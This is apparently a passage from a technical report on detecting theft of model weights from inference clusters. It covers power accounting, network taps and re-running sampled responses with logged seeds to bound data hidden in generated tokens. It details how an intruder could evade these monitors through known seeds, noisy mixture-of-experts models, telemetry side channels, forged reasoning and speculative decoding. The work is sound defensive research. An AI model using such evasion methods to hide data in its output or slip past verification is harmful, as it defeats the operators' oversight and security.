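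Accelerator time and power use can show whether the model generated the reported tokens. Generating a token takes computation, while copying stolen data into a response takes almost none. A cluster that reports full output while its accelerators are idle is therefore suspicious.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine this kind of check for treaties, where inspectors would look for work that a country has not declared. They calculate how much chip time the declared work explains:

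*chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)*

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so chip time or power alone doesn't directly show how many tokens were generated. Training is especially hard to judge because chips often repeat operations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations, but speculative decoding uses computation on guesses that the large model rejects.

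An operator who always runs the same model on the same hardware can measure how many tokens it produces per unit of energy, though some variation will remain. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 model. If the estimate is accurate to within 20 percent, up to 16 kB a second of false tokens could go undetected, so power measurements can detect only large frauds.

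An intruder can also keep the chips busy with pointless work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the code for unused computations, and consider this harder than catching someone who declares the same work twice. Cankaya proposes simulating memory and processor use and comparing it with the tokens generated, but cites no finished work that has tried this.

### What a 1 percent error can hide

No AI company appears to have published a measurement of how closely its outgoing bytes match its tokens. Neither Anthropic's announcement of its output limits nor the rules for Weight Enclaves include a figure for the error, so the 1 percent used here is an assumption.

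One percent of 80 kB a second is 0.8 kB a second. The table shows how long an intruder would take to send 1 TB by using all of the error that the operator tolerates.

| Error tolerated | Hidden data per cluster | One cluster | 100 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 kB a second | 4 years | 14.5 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 percent | 0.8 kB a second | 40 years | 145 days | 14.5 days |
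| 0.1 percent | 80 bytes a second | 400 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 0.01 percent | 8 bytes a second | 4,000 years | 40 years | 4 years |

An error of 1 percent is harmless for one cluster, but across 1,000 clusters it allows a theft in two weeks. If each cluster's hourly error is random and independent, adding up the counts from all 1,000 clusters reduces the error from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent. A leak of 0.1 percent from every cluster would then stand out within an hour or so. Adding up the counts doesn't reduce errors that all clusters share, such as a wrong overhead figure after a software update.

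### Accounting for a whole data centre

Several proposals for AI treaties would extend this accounting to everything that leaves a building. They rely on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link. A passive tap can be an optical splitter, which runs no software.

In Cankaya's working paper, taps record a fingerprint of every group of packets. The data centre's owner keeps the original data and a list of what each group contained, such as an answer to a particular request. Inspectors later pick groups at random. Inside a sealed facility, computers check that the stored data matches the fingerprints and the list, and re-run the work that supposedly produced it. The recorded activity is meant to account for all, or almost all, outgoing traffic.

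The number of random checks need not grow with the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 3,000 checks without a fault, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of records are false. If the aim is to limit how many bytes are stolen, the sample should favour large records, because a uniform sample could miss a single 100 GB file among millions of short answers.

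Cankaya recommends passive taps with random sampling mainly for the very fast links between accelerators. On the slower external links, active taps could receive all the traffic, clean up its headers and send it on. Even if that traffic were 100 times the estimate for streamed answers, the parts for a site with 200,000 accelerators would cost about 885,000 dollars, or 0.01 percent of the price of a comparable data centre.

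Storage is affordable too. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators would send up to 1,260 petabytes of streamed messages a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about 22.5 million euros. The example cluster's text comes to only 2.5 TB a year, so its operator could store all of it on one drive and check every byte.

The largest unknown is what else leaves a data centre. A tap on an outside link also captures administrators' sessions, file transfers and scheduling messages, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. If total traffic were 100 times the volume of the answers, the token count would account for only 1 percent of it. Matching bytes to tokens is much easier at the boundary of a single cluster, where the operator has already removed most other traffic. A tap captures traffic only on its own link, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that guards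 and inspections rule out any other connection.

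## Re-running a sample of responses to bound hidden data

An answer can pass every check described so far and still carry stolen data in its wording, because a model can phrase almost any answer in many ways. A content filter checks only whether the text looks normal. Inference verification is stricter because it compares each answer with what this model would have generated for the same prompt.

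### How a seed fixes the answer

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a small program called the sampler draws one at random. The sampler calculates its random draws from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same draws.

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 60 percent, "big" 30 percent and "huge" 10 percent. One common sampler lays these shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and uses the seed to pick a point. A point at 0.45 falls within the first 60 percent, so the sampler chooses "large". If the host sent "huge" instead, something is wrong, but a person who saw only the text could not have noticed because the sentence still reads well.

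The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* has five steps:

1. The server that passes on customers' requests logs every prompt and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a secret random sample of these records.
3. It runs each prompt and its complete answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position.
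4. At each position, it repeats the draw with the logged seed and estimates how likely honest numerical noise is to produce the token that the host sent.
5. It flags tokens whose likelihood is below a threshold, and the security team investigates when the flags add up.

In the third step, the trusted model reads the logged answer instead of writing its own. If it wrote its own, a single different token early on would change everything after it, and the two texts would no longer be comparable. Reading also takes less compute, since prefill processes roughly three to ten times as many tokens a second as decode.

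### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order in which an accelerator adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different part of the model, which makes the difference larger.

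In the example, noise might put the boundary between "large" and "big" at 0.6000 on the host and 0.6003 on the verification server. This difference doesn't matter if the seed gives 0.45. If it gives 0.6001, an honest host chooses "big" and the verification server chooses "large". The method therefore rates "big" as plausible at that position, but not "huge".

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured how often the tokens match. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts on several setups and checked them all on one reference machine.

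| How the answers were generated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip and software as the check | 99% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Same chip, model split over four | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Older chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different serving program | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Same chip and software, wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The summary figure of over 98 percent is thus slightly too high for the largest model, the only mixture-of-experts model of the three. The last row shows that most tokens are so predictable that the seed hardly matters. Only the other tokens, where several words would be plausible, could carry hidden data, and for those the seed determines which word is chosen.

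If inference were exactly repeatable, the verification server could require a perfect match. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, explains that operators rarely make it repeatable because both ways of doing so slow the system down. Processing requests in fixed groups severely reduces throughput. Rewriting the low-level arithmetic so that group size doesn't affect the output slows down every request, including those that don't need to be repeatable.

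### From accepted answers to a limit on hidden bits

The limit on hidden data comes from counting. If the check would accept *N* different answers to a prompt with a given seed, an intruder can choose among only those *N*, and the choice conveys at most log₂(*N*) bits. Added up over the positions in an answer,

*hidden bits ≤ sum of log₂(number of tokens the check accepts at each position)*

A position where the check accepts only one token can't carry hidden data. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and the check accepts two tokens at 10 positions and one everywhere else. The answer can then hide at most 10 bits, compared with about 8,800 bits if every token could be chosen freely from a vocabulary of 200,000. A stricter threshold accepts fewer tokens and lowers the limit, but it also flags more answers that contain no hidden data.

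This limit holds for any method of hiding data, known or unknown, even if the intruder has an outside accomplice who knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and co-authors think a skilled attacker with that information could come close to the limit.

The limit on hidden data is smaller if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. If 2 percent of positions accept two tokens and the rest accept one, the limit is about 0.02 bits a token. This holds only if the seed is longer than the answer, the random draws depend on the text so far, and the intruder has too little time to search for convenient answers. The limit should be smaller still if a trusted machine hands out the randomness one token at a time, but the paper's formula for that case, as printed, gives 0.86 bits a token for the same inputs, so it probably contains an error.

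### Results on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters

The experiments used 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. Likelihood alone was a flawed signal, because about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, which labels a low-likelihood token "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices before the random draw and "dangerous" if it is not. If the cutoff is the top eight choices, a suspicious token can convey at most 3 bits.

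On Qwen3-30B-A3B, re-running a sample of responses kept hidden data below 0.5 percent of what the tokens could otherwise carry. The earlier estimate that a theft would take over 200 days instead of one is based on this result. The table applies the 0.5 percent to the example cluster, which sends 44 kB of token numbers a second.

| Clusters the attacker controls | Time to send 1 TB using every token freely | Time with hidden data at 0.5 percent |
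|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 days | 144 years |
| 100 | 2.6 days | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 hours | 53 days |

The burden of this protection depends on the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check marks as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1 percent), but the introduction gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. The results section shows the trade-off only as curves and doesn't state the false-positive rate for the main result.

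Later tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues support the lower figure, at least for a small model. They applied the same classifier to honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. In one test set, 98.4 percent of simulated runs of 250 answers ended in a false alarm, which is about what to expect if four of the set's 250 answers contained a dangerous token. The set had 52,367 tokens, so around 0.008 percent of them were dangerous, or somewhat more if one answer contained several. For the three other models, every run ended in a false alarm, so their rates could be higher than 0.01 percent but not far below it.

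Even a false-flag rate of 0.01 percent per token is too high for an alarm at every flag. About one honest 500-token answer in 20 would contain a flagged token, and the example cluster would produce two false flags a second if the operator checked everything.

### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and co-authors left open how to combine flags from many answers, because an attacker might spread the data over one customer's answers, one machine's answers or everyone's. This choice strongly affects how often honest runs trigger false alarms. The simple first-alarm rule also missed one test attack completely, because the attack's tokens were classed only as suspicious and the rule ignored those.

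Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' multiplying score, described above for byte counts, does better. It evaluates whole answers, so it doesn't require the tokens within an answer to vary independently. Checking only whether an answer contains a mismatch would reveal little, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. The score therefore also accounts for how close to a tie the mismatches were, since honest noise often flips a near tie but rarely overturns a clear winner. The researchers set the score so that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm was at most 1 percent, and none occurred in their tests.

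They then tried it on simulated leaks by attackers with and without the seed. The last column gives the highest rate tested for attackers with the seed.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Answers until alarm, attacker without the seed (median) | Runs caught within 250 answers, attacker with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits a token |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 bits a token |
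| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 1.7% at 0.046 bits a token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 bits a token |

Keeping the seed secret therefore helps a lot. When the attacker knows it, detection depends on how noisy the model is, and the two mixture-of-experts models were noisy enough to hide the leak. The example cluster answers 250 requests in about six seconds, so a real monitor would have far more evidence, but that doesn't help if the leak causes no more mismatches than the operator measured on honest traffic.

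A leak of 0.030 bits a token from the example cluster amounts to 76 bytes a second. Leaking 1 TB would take one cluster about 400 years, or a thousand clusters five months. But a 32-byte decryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, which the cluster produces in less than half a second.

### What the operator has to trust

The calculated limit covers only data hidden in the tokens. Rinberg and co-authors assume that the host cannot send data out in any other way, such as through the timing of its messages. The gateway closes most of these side channels, but the operator deliberately allows others, including telemetry. In the example cluster, re-running limits an intruder to about 220 bytes a second in the answers, while the telemetry allowance is 2 kB a second. Once the operator verifies answers, telemetry is the faster way to steal the weights, taking 16 years for 1 TB instead of 144.

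The logs have to match the output actually sent. An intruder who could write them would record an honest answer and send a different one, so the gateway should write the log from the same token numbers it sends out. To protect the records afterwards, the paper suggests storing a fingerprint of each one in a Merkle tree, a structure in which changing any record changes the fingerprint at the top. If other systems keep copies of the fingerprints they have seen, an intruder has to alter every copy to hide a change.

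Every answer also needs a matching prompt, which the gateway already enforces through its request numbers. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. If the server checked 1 percent of answers and the intruder knew in advance which ones, the other 99 percent would be unprotected. It is safest to draw the sample only after the answers have been sent.

The seed needs similar care, because an intruder who can choose it can also choose among many answers that would all pass the check. The paper's main threat model lets outside attackers set seeds through the ordinary service, which conflicts with an appendix requiring that no attacker can influence them. To meet the stricter condition, the operator would generate every seed on a trusted machine outside the hosts, limit retries, and remove the seed setting that some customers use to get repeatable answers.

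The verification server needs the model's hidden reasoning to check an answer, because the answer depends on it, but the gateway never receives that reasoning. If the server accepted the host's copy without checking it, an intruder could write reasoning that leads the model to an answer containing stolen data, and the answer would pass. The host should therefore have to send its reasoning to the inner store before anyone picks the sample, and the server should check those tokens too. The limit on hidden data also rises, since any acceptable variation in the reasoning can lead to a different answer. At 0.02 bits per token, the limit for the agent task is 82 bits when all 4,100 generated tokens count, instead of 22 bits for the 1,100 that left the cluster.

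### Cost and the verification server's own copy of the weights

As with random checks on a whole data centre's traffic, the sample size needed does not depend on the total number of answers. If an intruder has altered 1 percent of the answers, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one altered answer, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of containing at least 100. The larger sample is 0.36 percent of the roughly 3.5 million answers the example cluster writes each day.

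An intruder could alter fewer answers so that the sample is less likely to catch one, but would then send out very little data. Hiding stolen data in every token of one answer in 10,000 would send out about 380 kB a day. At that rate, stealing 1 TB would take about 7,000 years from one cluster, or seven years from a thousand clusters.

Long conversations take more compute to check. For a coding agent's typical request of 195,000 tokens, the inference server reuses most of the computation from its KV cache, while a verification server without that cache has to process the whole request again. The verification server can avoid much of this repetition by waiting until the conversation ends and checking all the answers in one pass.

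The verification server needs the full model in memory. A host with eight 192 GB accelerators can hold the 1 TB example model. Adding this host increases the hardware by 10% for one ten-host cluster, or by 0.01% if a thousand such clusters share it.

That host also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs its own boundary. It needs to send much less than an inference server does. At four bytes per result, 12,460 checks a day produce 50 kB, and sending 1 TB at that rate would take more than 50,000 years. Logs can come in over a one-way link. They contain text that an attacker may have written, so the host should read them with a parser as simple as the gateway's.

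An intruder who took over the verification server could also make it report no problems. Rinberg and co-authors suggest running several servers managed by separate teams, or using a version of the code from before a known break-in. The operator can also occasionally insert altered answers into the logs to check whether the server flags them.

A verification server with different chips and software is less likely to share the inference server's flaws, but its results also differ more often from honest answers. In the DiFR measurements, using a different serving program raised mismatches on Qwen3-30B-A3B from almost none to 5 percent. Every extra mismatch makes it easier for an intruder to hide data.

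### Finding faults as well as thieves

Re-running responses also finds ordinary faults, which gives operators another reason to do it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The researchers tested their method on deliberately misconfigured models. It distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as compressing only the KV cache, took thousands of tokens to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a small change in sampling randomness when the honest baseline included several chip setups, but it could when the verification server matched the inference server exactly.

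In tests, short fingerprints of the model's activations revealed a compressed model after two tokens. They can't replace checking the tokens, though, because they show only that the right model processed the text, and an intruder could run any text through that model.

The version of *DiFR* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 adds that an operator can check any logged request long afterwards. After a break-in, the operator could recheck the stored answers to find out when the host began to deviate and put an upper bound on how much it leaked, provided that the logs and the old model version still exist.

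### Larger models and faster decoding

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 90 times as many. Size alone may not matter much, since honest answers from Qwen3-32B had fewer mismatches than those from the much smaller OLMoE. The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times as many mismatches as the others, so large models of that kind may also have more. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

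Responses from commercial services may vary more between runs than those from a laboratory machine. Rinberg and co-authors sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5 percent of the points where the text continued, the responses had two different next tokens, compared with 0.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine. If the check had to accept two tokens at 5 percent of positions, the limit on hidden data would be 0.05 bits a token, or 125 bytes a second for the example cluster. At that rate, sending 1 TB would take 250 years from one cluster, but three months from a thousand.

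The method could also work less well on unusual prompts. The tests used ordinary conversations, and an attacker who also has customer accounts could look for prompts with many near ties. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the method only slightly, but they are much shorter than an agent's 195,000 tokens.

Speculative decoding is the gap that matters most in practice, because many services use it and neither group tested it. The inference server would have to log, for each token, whether the large model accepted the small model's guess, replaced it or added a token of its own. The verification server would then have to run both models. Some versions accept any guess to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, even if it would have drawn a different token. More tokens would then pass verification, which leaves more room for hidden data.
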